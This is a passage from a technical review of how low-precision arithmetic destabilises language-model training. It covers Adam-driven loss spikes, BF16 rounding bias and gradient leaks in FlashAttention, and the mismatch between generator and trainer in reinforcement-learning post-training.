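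Chen and colleagues found something similar in a 162-million-parameter model with short loss spikes. At the peak of one spike, a single prediction had a loss of 610. Replacing the word before it with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7. Yet skipping the batches with unusually high losses and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only postponed the next spike. Adding learned gains to the normalisation layers nearly eliminated short spikes in five paired runs, so the model's design mattered more than the particular batch.

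*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a language model with about 300 billion parameters, attributes spikes to interactions between the data and the optimiser's state. Its training system skipped the update when a spike began and reinserted the same data at random into later batches. This improved training, which also suggests that the data was harmful only at certain moments.

Adam's average of squared gradients, $v$, can cause spikes without any rounding. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, demonstrate this on the function $\theta^2/2$. As the gradient shrinks, so does $v$, and the effective learning rate $\eta/\sqrt v$ grows. With $\beta_1=0.9$ the optimiser becomes unstable when this rate reaches

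$$2\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}=38.$$

The gradient then starts growing again, but $v$ keeps falling because it consists mostly of old values. In one run, $v$ took 63 steps to catch up, and the loss spiked in the meantime. Lowering $\beta_2$ makes $v$ react faster, and it reduced the number of spikes in a language model with 187 million parameters. *COPUS* describes a related case, in which spikes follow an increase in batch size because the learning rate rises at once while $v$ still reflects the old gradients.

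This delay can't fully explain the late failures. Chen and colleagues used a fairly low $\beta_2$ of 0.95, and an FP32 output layer prevented failure with the same optimiser settings. Adam still contributes to those failures, because its unequal values of $v$ across tokens cause the drift.

Sharp curvature is another cause of loss spikes that doesn't involve rounding. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), a review, illustrates this with a model that fits the product of two weights to a single target. At a learning rate of 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps. The weights then settle where the curvature is 2.01, just below the stability limit of $2/0.95\approx2.11$. The review treats the cause of spikes in large pretraining runs as an open question.

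Restarting a large run from a checkpoint before the spike, with only the output layer changed to FP32, would help separate these causes. If the spike disappeared in repeated restarts, rounding in that layer would be the likely cause. When Nemotron 3 Ultra diverged for the second time, NVIDIA tested switching from FP4 to BF16, but that test can't rule out errors caused by BF16 itself.

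## Gradient errors in low-precision attention

Attention blocks also contain a softmax, and its scores can grow during training just as output logits do. For every token, the block computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query $q$ with the keys $k_j$ of that token and the ones before it, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values $v_j$:

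$$s_j=\alpha\,q\cdot k_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}},\qquad o=\sum_j p_j v_j.$$

The factor $\alpha$ is usually one over the square root of the vectors' dimension, or 1/8 for the common dimension of 64. Each block runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel.

### How FlashAttention works

For 4,096 tokens, a full table of scores has 16.8 million entries per head, and moving it in and out of memory is the main bottleneck. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, never stores the table. It goes through the keys in blocks and keeps three running quantities for each query: the largest score so far ($m$), the sum of the exponentials $e^{s_j-m}$, and the sum of the values weighted by those exponentials. When a block contains a new largest score, the program multiplies both old sums by $e^{m_{\text{old}}-m_{\text{new}}}$ before adding the new terms.

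Suppose the first block has scores of 1 and 3, and the second has a score of 4. After the first block, $m=3$ and the sum is $e^{-2}+1=1.135$. The second block increases $m$ from 3 to 4, so the sum becomes $1.135\,e^{-1}+1=1.418$, the same as if all three scores had been processed at once. At the end, the program divides the weighted values by this sum, rounds the output $o$ to BF16 and saves it for the backward pass.

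The backward pass recomputes the weights $p_j$ block by block. Let $do$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, and let $a_j=do\cdot v_j$. The gradients for the scores and the query are

$$g_j=p_j(a_j-\delta),\qquad dq=\alpha\sum_j g_jk_j,\qquad \delta=\sum_i p_ia_i.$$

Computing $\delta$ from this definition would take an extra pass over all the keys. FlashAttention avoids this by computing $do\cdot o$, which equals $\sum_i p_i\,(do\cdot v_i)$ and needs only the saved output. For all queries together, $\delta=\mathrm{rowsum}(dO\circ O)$, where $\circ$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry.

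The shortcut makes the gradient depend on the rounding error in the saved output. If one key has a weight of 0.9999 with $a_1=10$ and another has the rest with $a_2=9$, then $\delta=9.9999$ and $a_1-\delta=0.0001$. An error of 0.2% in $\delta$ changes that difference to about 0.02, which is 200 times too large. This is cancellation, and it is worst when attention concentrates on one key. An error $\Delta$ in $\delta$ changes every $g_j$ by $-\Delta p_j$, so the query gradient changes by

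$$-\alpha\,\Delta\,\bar k,\qquad \bar k=\sum_j p_jk_j,$$

where $\bar k$ is the average key, weighted by attention.

*Is Flash Attention Stable?* (Golden, Hsia and colleagues, 2024) reports an early measurement of FlashAttention's rounding error. In a single BF16 forward pass, FlashAttention's output deviated about ten times as much as ordinary attention's. The paper's upper bound on the effect on the weights during training was still two to five times smaller than the effect of low-precision training. However, the gradient can have a very large error even when the error in the output is small.

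### A GPT-2 run that explodes in BF16

By then, users of nanoGPT, a small open-source program for training GPT-2, had reported runs that diverged with FlashAttention in BF16. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) describes a similar divergence, in which the query, key and value weights grew fastest in the second block. Qiu and Yao (2026), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, found a cause of one such GPT-2 failure by running parts of the computation in higher precision.

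Su Jianlin (苏剑林, 2025) notes in *Low-Precision Attention May Have Biased Rounding Errors*, a commentary written after several exchanges with Qiu and Yao, that the run also failed with a block as long as the whole sequence, so processing the keys in blocks was not the cause. The problem was confined to the second layer, where the gradient error came from $\delta$, and the error in $\delta$ came from the saved output. Qiu and Yao traced the error in the output to the product of the exponentials and the values. Computing only this product in FP32 was enough to keep training stable.

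The next question is why such small errors don't cancel over thousands of tokens. The weight matrix that produces the queries receives a gradient contribution from every token $T$. With $x_T$ as the layer's input for that token and $\Delta_T$ as its error in $\delta$, the error in the weight gradient is

$$-\alpha\sum_T \Delta_T\,x_T\bar k_T^{\mathsf T}.$$

Each term is a number times a rank-one matrix. Qiu and Yao found that these matrices looked alike across tokens and training steps. The $\Delta_T$ were also positive more often than negative, so the errors kept pushing the weights in the same direction. If the signs had been random, the terms would have mostly cancelled. The largest singular value of the weight matrix grew, the activations grew with it, and the loss exploded.

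### Rounding in one direction

The bias in $\Delta_T$ comes from BF16 additions that round the same way each time. In the affected rows, two or more keys share the largest score, so their exponentials are exactly 1 and the program adds their values unchanged. In the feature that Qiu and Yao examined, most values were negative. Their worked example has an exact total of −4.70399. Two BF16 values such as −2.34375 and −2.359375 account for −4.703125 of this, and many keys with tiny weights account for the remaining −0.00087.

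BF16 numbers between 4 and 8 are 1/32 apart, and −4.703125 lies exactly halfway between −4.6875 and −4.71875. Without the tiny remainder, it would round to −4.6875, because ties go to the number whose last binary digit is 0. The remainder moves the total past the midpoint, so it rounds to −4.71875, an error of −0.0148.

Such ties are common. Two BF16 numbers between 2 and 4 are multiples of 1/64, so about half of their sums fall midway between multiples of 1/32. The rule for ties should round half of these up and half down, but a remainder with the same sign as the sum makes them all round away from zero. When the sum isn't a tie, rounding drops only the remainder. On average, the result is therefore too large in magnitude by almost a quarter of the 1/32 spacing. This bias comes from the data, since each rounding is correct under round to nearest.

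A negative error in the output makes $\delta$ too large wherever the output's gradient is also negative. For the token that Qiu and Yao traced, both were negative in the two features with the largest errors.

Attention sinks make repeated row maxima more likely. A sink is a token, often the first in the text, that receives a large share of attention from many queries. Its score is often the largest in the row, so its exponential is 1, and the maximum is repeated if a second key has the same rounded score. In the failing run, rows with repeated maxima became more frequent before the loss exploded, around step 7,000. Qiu and Yao also found repeated maxima and similar rank-one matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, though they don't claim that this model would fail in BF16.

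### Changing the shift inside the softmax

Qiu and Yao's remedy uses the softmax's shift invariance. The program normally subtracts the largest score $r$ of a row. If that score occurs more than once, their version subtracts a different number:

$$m=\begin{cases}\beta r & \text{if } r>0,\\ 0 & \text{if } r<0,\end{cases}\qquad \beta>1.$$

With $r=3$ and $\beta=2$, the largest exponential is $e^{-3}\approx0.05$ instead of 1. Multiplying a value by 0.05 gives a product with more significant digits than BF16 holds, so the sums no longer fall systematically on midpoints. With $\beta=7$, training was stable in the run that had previously exploded. The change did not alter the backward pass. The failure mechanism was the same on two NVIDIA processors and one from Huawei.

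Subtracting a fixed extra amount from every row would not work as well, because it would consistently round the exponentials in one direction. When the values share a sign, these rounding errors would introduce a new bias in the output.

Su Jianlin instead argues that the remedy works because the larger shift makes the tiny terms underflow to zero, so ties round evenly again. That can happen only when the scores are large. For moderate scores, the shift shrinks the large and small terms by the same factor, and floating-point numbers keep their relative sizes. Qiu and Yao's account of the extra digits covers both large and moderate scores.

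Su Jianlin raises a stronger objection, that concentrated attention might mean training has already gone wrong. The bias occurs only when attention concentrates on very few tokens, but in a small, healthy model he found that the top token received less than 0.2 of the attention on average, and that it took the top 400 to reach 0.9. The Kimi K2 language model's developers saw similar trouble in the second to fourth layers, and more often with Muon than with Adam. Biased rounding alone doesn't explain why the optimiser or layer should matter.

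### A gradient error without a crash

A second case allows a more direct test of what comes first. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one that studied output logits, describes a 450-million-parameter language model trained on 50 billion tokens with FlashAttention-3, a version of FlashAttention for NVIDIA's Hopper chips. Training looked healthy for 25 billion tokens. The gradient norm then grew a thousandfold, although nothing overflowed and no NaN appeared, and the loss ended 0.2 above that of an otherwise identical run with FP32 attention.

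The fault was in two of the 24 layers, where almost every query put nearly all its attention on one key. The team took the model after 33.6 billion tokens and recomputed only the attention gradients of those two layers in FP32. The attention outputs and the loss stayed identical to the last bit, but the median gradient norm of the whole model fell from 5,354 to 18, which means almost all of the gradient had been rounding error.

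Most of that error came from the saved output, through the same formula for $\delta$ as in the GPT-2 run. In one example, the output was off by only 0.2%, but the error in the query gradient was about 100 times as large as the gradient itself. Giving the backward pass a more accurate output, still in BF16, reduced the norm to 20.

The output error here had a different cause from the one Qiu and Yao describe. The FlashAttention-3 kernel, the program that runs on the chip, scales each score and subtracts the scaled maximum in one instruction that rounds only once. But the kernel has already rounded the scaled maximum, so for the largest score the difference is that rounding error instead of zero. When the scaled maximum is near 50,000, neighbouring FP32 numbers are 0.004 apart, so the error can reach 0.002. The kernel computes the weight by raising 2 to this difference, which gives $2^{0.002}$,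 or 1.0014, instead of 1. It rounds the weight to 1 when it multiplies the values but keeps 1.0014 in the sum by which it divides. An output dominated by one key is then off by about 0.14%.

Developers had known about this fault since 2024 because it could produce NaNs for extreme scores. FlashAttention-2 got an optional fix, off by default, but FlashAttention-3 did not. Subtracting the maximum before scaling removes the fault, and with this change the 450-million-parameter run stayed stable to the end.

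### The leak from rounding the score gradient

Even with the repaired forward pass, the errors in the query gradients of the affected layers were larger than the gradients themselves. These errors did not show in the gradient norm of the whole model, because the true query gradient is tiny when attention is concentrated on one key.

The remaining error arises when the kernel rounds the score gradients $g_j$ to BF16 before multiplying them by the keys. Exact score gradients sum to zero, like those of the output softmax, so adding the same vector to every key leaves the query gradient unchanged. Rounding breaks the zero sum. If $t_j=g_j+e_j$ are the rounded gradients and $\rho$ is their sum, then

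$$\alpha\sum_j t_jk_j-dq=\alpha\sum_j e_j(k_j-\bar k)+\alpha\rho\,\bar k.$$

The first term on the right is an ordinary rounding error, proportional to the differences between keys. The term $\alpha\rho\bar k$, which Chen and colleagues call the leak, is proportional to the average key.

Their example with four keys has no error in the forward pass. The keys share a first coordinate of 65,536, and their second coordinates are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The query is zero, so each key has a weight of 1/4, and $\alpha=1/8$.

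| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score gradient | $1+3/1024$ | $-1$ | $-3/1024$ | 0 | 0 |
| Rounded to BF16 | 1 | $-1$ | $-3/1024$ | 0 | $-3/1024$ |

Just above 1, BF16 numbers are 8/1024 apart, so $1+3/1024$ rounds to 1. The other entries are exact. The first coordinate of the query gradient should be zero, but the program computes

$$\tfrac18\times65{,}536\times\left(-\tfrac{3}{1024}\right)=-24.$$

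The second coordinate comes out correctly as −0.126, so the leak is about 190 times as large as the true gradient. An FP32 accumulator can't remove the leak, because even the exact sum of its inputs is wrong.

With two keys, the leak relative to the true gradient can reach

$$2u\,\frac{\|\bar k\|}{\|k_1-k_2\|}.$$

If the average key is 100 times as long as the distance between the keys, the bound is 78% in BF16. This bound doesn't depend on how attention is split between the two keys. In the actual kernel, however, concentrated attention increases the relative error, because errors in the saved output also prevent the score gradients from summing to zero, and these errors don't shrink along with the true gradient.

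### Restoring the zero sum

Chen and colleagues remove the leak with a projection called GProj. It subtracts a multiple of the weights from the rounded gradients:

$$t_j^{\perp}=t_j-\frac{\rho}{m}\,r_j,\qquad m=\sum_j r_j,$$

where $r_j$ are the attention weights rounded to BF16. The program has to divide by $m$ because rounded weights don't always sum to exactly 1. The corrected gradients sum to zero whatever caused the excess, so the projection also removes most of the effect of an error in $\delta$.

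In the four-key example, the correction adds $3/4096$ to every entry, which makes the first coordinate of the query gradient exactly zero. The second coordinate shifts by about 0.4%, because the projection removes the leak but leaves ordinary rounding error. For an exact forward pass, the team proves that the remaining error is at most $\alpha u\,\sigma_k\sigma_a$, a bound that no longer includes the average key. Here $\sigma_k$ and $\sigma_a$ are the attention-weighted spreads of the keys and of the $a_j$.

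The program never has to store the corrected gradients. For the query it computes

$$dq=\alpha\Big(\sum_j t_jk_j-\frac{\rho}{m}\sum_j r_jk_j\Big),$$

which adds one matrix product to the existing backward pass. The key gradient needs a second pass, because $\rho/m$ is known only after a query has met all its keys. GProj also keeps the repaired forward pass, since the projection can't recover differences between the $a_j$ that rounding has already erased.

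The next table compares the methods. Errors are measured against FP64 and are medians over eight attention inputs saved from the failing run. The final loss is an average over the last 0.84 billion tokens, and the times are for complete training steps with 4,096 tokens.

| Attention | Error in query gradient | Error in key gradient | Final loss | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3 | 773% | 85.6% | 1.866 | none |
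| With repaired forward pass | 219% | 13.3% | 1.679 | not reported |
| GProj | 0.34% | 0.37% | 1.665 | 4.7% |
| FP32, optimised kernel | 0.39% | 0.37% | 1.665 | 33.4% |

The last three rows differ little in loss, and each method had only one run. The attention scores differ far more. After 33.6 billion tokens, the typical score in the twelfth layer was about 49,000 with the repaired forward pass and 7 with either GProj or FP32 attention. The GProj run used the same repaired forward pass and differed only in how it computed gradients, so in this model the gradient error drove the growth of the scores. Larger scores came with larger keys, which increased the error further.

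This result bears on Su Jianlin's question. Rounding error at least partly caused the concentrated attention here, since preventing the error also prevented the concentration.

On inputs from the healthy runs, unmodified FlashAttention-3 was as accurate as NVIDIA's attention kernel, so the 773% error arose in a model that was already failing. On inputs from the failing run, FlashAttention-2 had the same errors as unmodified FlashAttention-3, while NVIDIA's kernel and PyTorch's fast kernels were about as inaccurate as the repaired version, with query gradients off by more than 200%.

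Another remedy, key smoothing, subtracts the plain average of the keys before attention. It delayed the growth of the gradient norm by about 3 billion tokens, but the run ended with a loss of 1.903, worse than with no remedy. When a query attends almost entirely to one key, $\bar k$ is practically that key, and subtracting the average over all the keys doesn't remove it.

Attention gradients can also explode for reasons other than rounding error. The team trained smaller models, with 102 million parameters and a standard architecture, at normal and fourfold learning rates. The runs at the higher rate became unstable, with gradient norms in the thousands. At the largest peak, the norm was 4,914 with the ordinary backward pass and 4,989 with FP32 attention gradients, so the peak was not an artefact of rounding in the attention gradients. These runs were much shorter, at about 260 million tokens,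 and their queries stayed much smaller than those in the failing layers.

### A dispute over the shifted softmax

Chen and colleagues also tested Qiu and Yao's remedy, using a port whose results matched the released code byte for byte. On the eight saved inputs, the remedy gave errors of 1,307% in the query gradients and 264% in the key gradients, worse than unmodified FlashAttention-3. The training run fell behind after about 2.5 billion tokens, and its loss stalled near 2.3. The team stopped it at 13.2 billion tokens.

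They attribute the error to underflow in the shift rule. The released code uses $\beta=2$, so in a row with a repeated maximum $r$, no exponential exceeds $e^{-r}$. To avoid dividing by zero, the code also replaces any block's sum below $10^{-10}$ with $10^{-10}$. Once $r$ passes about 24, the exponentials of two tied maxima add up to less than this limit, so the code divides by too large a number. Near-ties are common at large scores because BF16 numbers above 128 are at least 1 apart. After 12.6 billion tokens, about half the queries in the last nine layers had sums below the limit in every block, and their attention output no longer resembled the correct one.

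The underflow is a real defect in the rule, and a larger $\beta$, such as the 7 in Qiu and Yao's main experiment, causes it sooner. In their appendix, they warn of underflow if the shift applies to every row, so they limit it to rows with repeated maxima. This restriction protects a model only while repeated maxima are rare or small.

The test does not refute Qiu and Yao's explanation of the GPT-2 failure. Their code also keeps intermediate results and gradient sums in BF16, where FlashAttention-3 uses FP32, so the accuracy figures reflect the whole implementation and not only the shift. The two studies agree that errors in the saved output reach the query gradient through $\delta$, but they differ on where those errors start and on whether correcting the output is enough. Qiu and Yao judged their remedy by whether training stayed stable, and the repaired FlashAttention-3 run was also stable,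 despite the errors in its query gradients. Their paper predates the criticism and so doesn't answer it.

### Query-key normalisation and other safeguards

Many recent models limit attention scores directly. Query-key normalisation rescales every query and key to a fixed root mean square before they are multiplied, often followed by a learned gain. With vectors of length 64 and gains of 1, no score can exceed 8. Scores can reach the tens of thousands only if the gains become very large. Wortsman and colleagues used this method to counter growing attention scores in small-scale experiments.

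Normalisation also limits the length of the average key, and therefore the absolute size of the leak, but the relative error can still be large if the keys lie close together. Two keys of norm 8 that differ by 0.08 have the same ratio of 100 as before, so the bound is again 78%. Chen and colleagues trained without query-key normalisation, and GPT-2 doesn't have it, so neither study shows how much of the problem remains in models that use it.

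*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes another way to control the scores, QK-clip, which rescales the query and key weights during training. The team used it to train a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. This is good evidence that QK-clip works at scale, but it doesn't show whether rounding had been increasing the scores.

For its successor, Kimi K3, the company keeps the attention output in FP32 during training, according to Chen and colleagues. This makes $\delta$ more accurate but doesn't change how the score gradients are rounded. In the four-key example, the saved output is already exact, so the answer is still −24. Chen and colleagues didn't train a model with only this change, so its effect on a long run is unknown outside Kimi K3.

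GProj has been tested in only a few settings. The kernel supports BF16 on Hopper chips with vectors of length 64, and its overhead will probably rise with longer sequences, where attention takes up more of each training step. Nobody has reported applying GProj to the GPT-2 run that Qiu and Yao repaired. That test would show whether correcting the backward pass can prevent the failure without changing the softmax.

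## Rounding in reinforcement learning of language models

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates its own training text, so rounding can change the data as well as the gradients. The model generates several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. An answer's advantage $A$ is its score minus the average score for that problem.

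Two programs share the work of reinforcement learning. An inference engine such as vLLM, here called the generator, writes the answers quickly. The trainer then recomputes the probability of every token in those answers, computes the gradients and updates the weights. The method assumes that both programs follow the same policy, meaning that they assign the same probability to every possible next token.

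Write $\pi$ for the trainer's probabilities and $\mu$ for the generator's. For a problem $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the importance ratio is

$$\rho(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t,\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

If the policies differ, multiplying each answer's gradient by the ratio $\rho(y)$ corrects for the answers that the generator writes too often or too rarely. Small differences per token can make this ratio extreme. If every $\rho_t$ is 1.01, the ratio for 2,000 tokens is about 440 million. If the 1% errors have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the ratio typically differs from 1 by a factor of about 1.6.

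Most systems also clip the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the generator sampled it. Once this ratio has moved more than about 20% from 1 in the direction the token's advantage favours, the token's gradient becomes zero. Clipping is meant to limit policy changes, but it also takes effect when rounding error moves the ratio past the same threshold.

### Different probabilities from the same weights

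The generator and trainer add numbers in different orders and use different kernels, so their rounding errors differ. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example in which the generator produced "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The two programs assigned nearly the same probabilities to most of these tokens, but after "states" the trainer assigned the highest probability to a colon and a line break. In a typical batch, the average difference in log-probability was small, but the largest was close to 1, which is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

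VeXact, a generator built to isolate the effect, reproduces the trainer's probabilities bit for bit. When a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model was trained with vLLM as the generator, it improved until step 280, then its average training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached 0.753. The learning method was the same in both runs, so this is strong evidence that mismatch alone can cause collapse.

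Using the generator's own recorded probabilities in the clipped ratio didn't solve the problem. In a test with a smaller model, 17.3% of token probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage after an update with this method, compared with none with VeXact.

A simpler remedy is to use FP16, which has finer spacing than BF16. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* found that the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller in FP16. Its main test used 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model solved 20% to 80% of the time, so a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. In BF16, the standard method GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. FP16 runs reached about 99%.

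Later experiments show that BF16 runs can be stable when the generator and trainer round in the same places, although the paper calls low precision the root cause. A compiler can fuse several operations into one kernel that keeps intermediate results in FP32, whereas separate kernels often round each result to BF16. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) tested all four combinations of compiled and uncompiled generator and trainer. Training was stable when both were compiled or both were uncompiled, and it collapsed when only one was compiled.

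Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, saw the same collapse only when vLLM's compiler optimisations were on. Turning the optimisations off prevented the collapse and slowed each step by less than 2%.

Ke and colleagues traced the problem mainly to RoPE, which encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its query and key. Each rotated number is a sum or difference of two products. Rounding the products to BF16 before subtracting them can lose much of the result to cancellation, while keeping them in FP32 loses far less.

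Keeping the trainer's RoPE calculation in FP32, as the compiled generator does, prevented collapse in all four models tested, all from the Qwen family. It added at most about 2% to the trainer's computing time, but reduced the KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the generator's and trainer's probabilities, by only 3% to 22%. Average mismatch is therefore a poor guide to whether a run will collapse. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in some parts of the network disturb the updates more than others, but they haven't tested this directly.

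### Does the learning rate cause the mismatch?

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat mismatch as an optimisation problem. In their runs, the mismatch and gradient noise grew together, and accuracy collapsed around step 300. Lowering the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ suppressed the mismatch. They suspect that large updates move the weights into regions where the network magnifies rounding errors.

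They also prove a bound on the gradient error that grows with the square of the answer's length. In their runs, answers tripled in length within a few steps, well before the collapse. They used this increase to decide when to start halving the learning rate, which stabilised models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

The VeXact experiments show that a run can stay stable without a lower learning rate if the mismatch is removed. The two findings are compatible if rounding starts the mismatch and large updates help it grow. The conflicting results on FP16 are harder to reconcile, since Zhang and colleagues report that it was not enough to prevent collapse in their test.

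### When rounding changes the choice of expert

Mixture-of-experts models have a further source of mismatch. In each layer, a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied for the last slot, a rounding error can decide which one processes the token. The layer's output then changes by the difference between the two experts' outputs, which can be far larger than the original error.

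In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the routing choices of a generator and a trainer on the same answers. About 10% of router decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two was 0.0015 per token, compared with 0.00064 for a model without experts. Over 2,000 tokens this adds up to 3, so the trainer would typically give an answer about a twentieth of the probability the generator gave it.

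The proposed remedy, routing replay, records the generator's choice of experts and makes the trainer use the same ones. The trainer still computes how much weight each chosen expert gets, so the router still receives gradients. Replay halved the KL divergence to 0.00075 and made large differences in token probability about ten times rarer, but it slowed training by 3.45%.

The remaining divergence is close to that of the model without experts, which is consistent with ordinary rounding causing most of it. This explanation fits measurements by Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, where rounding explained the many small differences between the programs, while routing disagreements greatly increased the number of extreme ones.

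*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) points out that weight updates between generation and training can also change which experts are chosen. Replaying the old choices may then keep gradients from reaching experts that the updated router would select, according to *PR2* (2026).

### Correcting with the importance ratio

Instead of removing the mismatch, a program can multiply each token's gradient by its importance ratio. Yu and colleagues show how this ratio depends on the model's confidence. If the trainer gives a token probability $p$, and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for it, then

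$$\rho_t=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

For $e^{\varepsilon}=2$, the ratio is 1.9 when $p=0.1$ but only 1.01 when $p=0.99$. The measured size of $\varepsilon$ hardly varied with confidence, so uncertain tokens produce most of the extreme ratios.

The exact correction is right on average but can be very noisy. For a trained mixture-of-experts model, a few tokens with huge ratios made the bound on the gradient's squared error more than 20 times larger than without correction. Practical methods therefore cap the ratio, ignore tokens with extreme ratios, or reject whole answers. Yu and colleagues use a cap of $1+\lambda(1-p)$, which is stricter for tokens with a higher probability $p$. This cap gave the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks for each of three models.

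No single correction has worked reliably across studies. In the FP16 study, capping individual token ratios only delayed collapse, while rejecting whole answers kept training stable but slow. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, capping token ratios was the only correction that prevented collapse. Combining token capping with answer rejection came closest to the VeXact results. Even a perfect correction optimises the trainer's policy rather than the generator's, which produces the answers users get.

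### A generator that lags behind the optimiser

Rounding also affects the weights that the trainer sends to the generator. These are usually a BF16 copy of the FP32 master weights, rounded to nearest, so small updates don't change the copy until their sum is large enough. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a weight of 0.02 that starts on a BF16 value needs about 61 Adam steps in the same direction before its copy changes.

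*bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* reports that only 0.4% to 0.5% of the generator's weights changed per step in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and that the generator's policy was 50 to 150 steps behind the optimiser's. In one experiment on 64 logic puzzles, a single update raised accuracy from 17% to 84% with an FP32 generator, while accuracy with a BF16 generator stayed at 19% through three updates.

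The usual check, which compares the trainer's token probabilities with the generator's, can't detect this lag. The trainer also rounds the master weights to BF16 for its forward pass, so both sets of probabilities come from the same copy and stay close however far the master weights have moved. During training, the average difference in log-probability per token between the trainer and the generator stayed near 0.01. The same difference, measured between the master weights and the BF16 copy, grew to between 0.10 and 0.45.

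The gradient is therefore correct for the BF16 copy, but the optimiser applies it to master weights that have already changed. The optimiser can keep moving a weight in one direction for many steps before the answers change.

Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) reports a case where the difference does enter the ratio. The trainer computed in FP32 from the master weights, while the generator used BF16. The task was only to write shorter answers, but a 0.6-billion-parameter model failed to learn it in 100 steps. The spread of the log-probability differences caused by precision grew from 0.043 at the start to 0.244 at step 50, probably in part because the master weights moved away from their BF16 copy.

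A log-probability difference of 0.25 gives a ratio of 1.28, above the clipping limit of 1.2. If the advantage is positive, the token loses its gradient even though the generator's policy hasn't changed. At step 5, 17.2% of tokens lost their gradient this way, compared with 0.4% because of real policy changes. Training succeeded when Hugging Face disabled clipping or computed the ratio with a BF16 forward pass. The BF16 forward pass makes the ratio reliable but doesn't remove the lag.

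### Unbiased copies of the weights

To remove the lag, *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* makes the BF16 copy with either stochastic rounding or error feedback. Error feedback adds the remainder from rounding one copy into the next, much as compensated summation does. The trainer also has to use exactly the same copy in its forward pass. Making only one of these changes either had little effect or ended in collapse.

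| How the program makes the generator's copy | Trainer rounds the master weights itself | Trainer uses the generator's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Round to nearest | the usual method, with lag | practically the same as the usual method |
| Stochastic rounding or error feedback | collapse | the full remedy |

With error feedback but no shared copy, accuracy fell to zero in all four long runs. When the generator used stochastic rounding but the trainer still rounded to nearest, their weights differed, and a small model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 61% to 13% by step 19. The share of clipped tokens rose with the number of weights that changed in each new copy.

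The study compared the full remedy with round to nearest in 25 pairs of runs, using models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The remedy was ahead by more than one percentage point in 18 pairs, within one point in six and behind in one. The average gain was 6.1 points, but the published results imply that more than half of the total gain came from three pairs on zebra puzzles, a kind of logic puzzle. The average gain across the other 22 pairs was about 2.5 points.

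On the zebra puzzles, accuracy with round to nearest peaked at 57% and then fell to 33% on average. Three runs with the remedy ended between 62% and 70%, but a fourth dropped to 34% in its last 15 steps. The remedy therefore made collapse less common but did not always prevent it.

The lag can also make a saved model worse than its training results suggest. In one round-to-nearest run on programming problems, the BF16 copy solved 59.8% while the FP32 master weights solved 9.1%. The master weights contained small changes that had never affected an answer during training. Converting saved master weights to FP16 preserved many of these changes, so the FP16 model scored far below the BF16 one. With the remedy, the master weights and their copies stayed within three percentage points of each other.

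Making an unbiased copy of 1.7 billion weights took 22 to 38 milliseconds, while a training step took at least 31 seconds. But more weights change at each step, so systems that send only the changed weights to the generator would have to send 5 to 30 times as much.

### Slower learning without mismatch

Nazemi and colleagues tested whether BF16 still has a disadvantage when the generator and trainer produce identical log-probabilities for the same weights and inputs. BF16 training didn't collapse, but it needed more iterations than FP16 training to reach the same reward. After four optimiser steps, 1.16% of the BF16 weights had changed, compared with 9.21% of the FP16 weights.

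In simulated formats with the exponent range of BF16 and one, two or three extra significand digits, each extra digit made learning faster, and the format with three closely tracked FP16. BF16 with stochastic rounding also matched FP16 on models with 1.5, 14 and 30 billion parameters. Doubling the BF16 learning rate closed the gap as well, but at high rewards it moved the model about 1.5 times as far from its starting policy as FP16 did.

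These experiments help separate mismatch from lost updates.

| Experiment | Generator and trainer agree exactly? | Rounding of the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default BF16, Ke and colleagues | no | to nearest in BF16 | collapse |
| Matched BF16, Nazemi and colleagues | yes | to nearest in BF16 | stable but slower than FP16 |
| Matched FP16, Nazemi and colleagues | yes | to nearest in FP16 | stable and faster |
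| BF16 with stochastic rounding, Nazemi and colleagues | no, but compiler optimisations off | stochastic | about as fast as FP16 |

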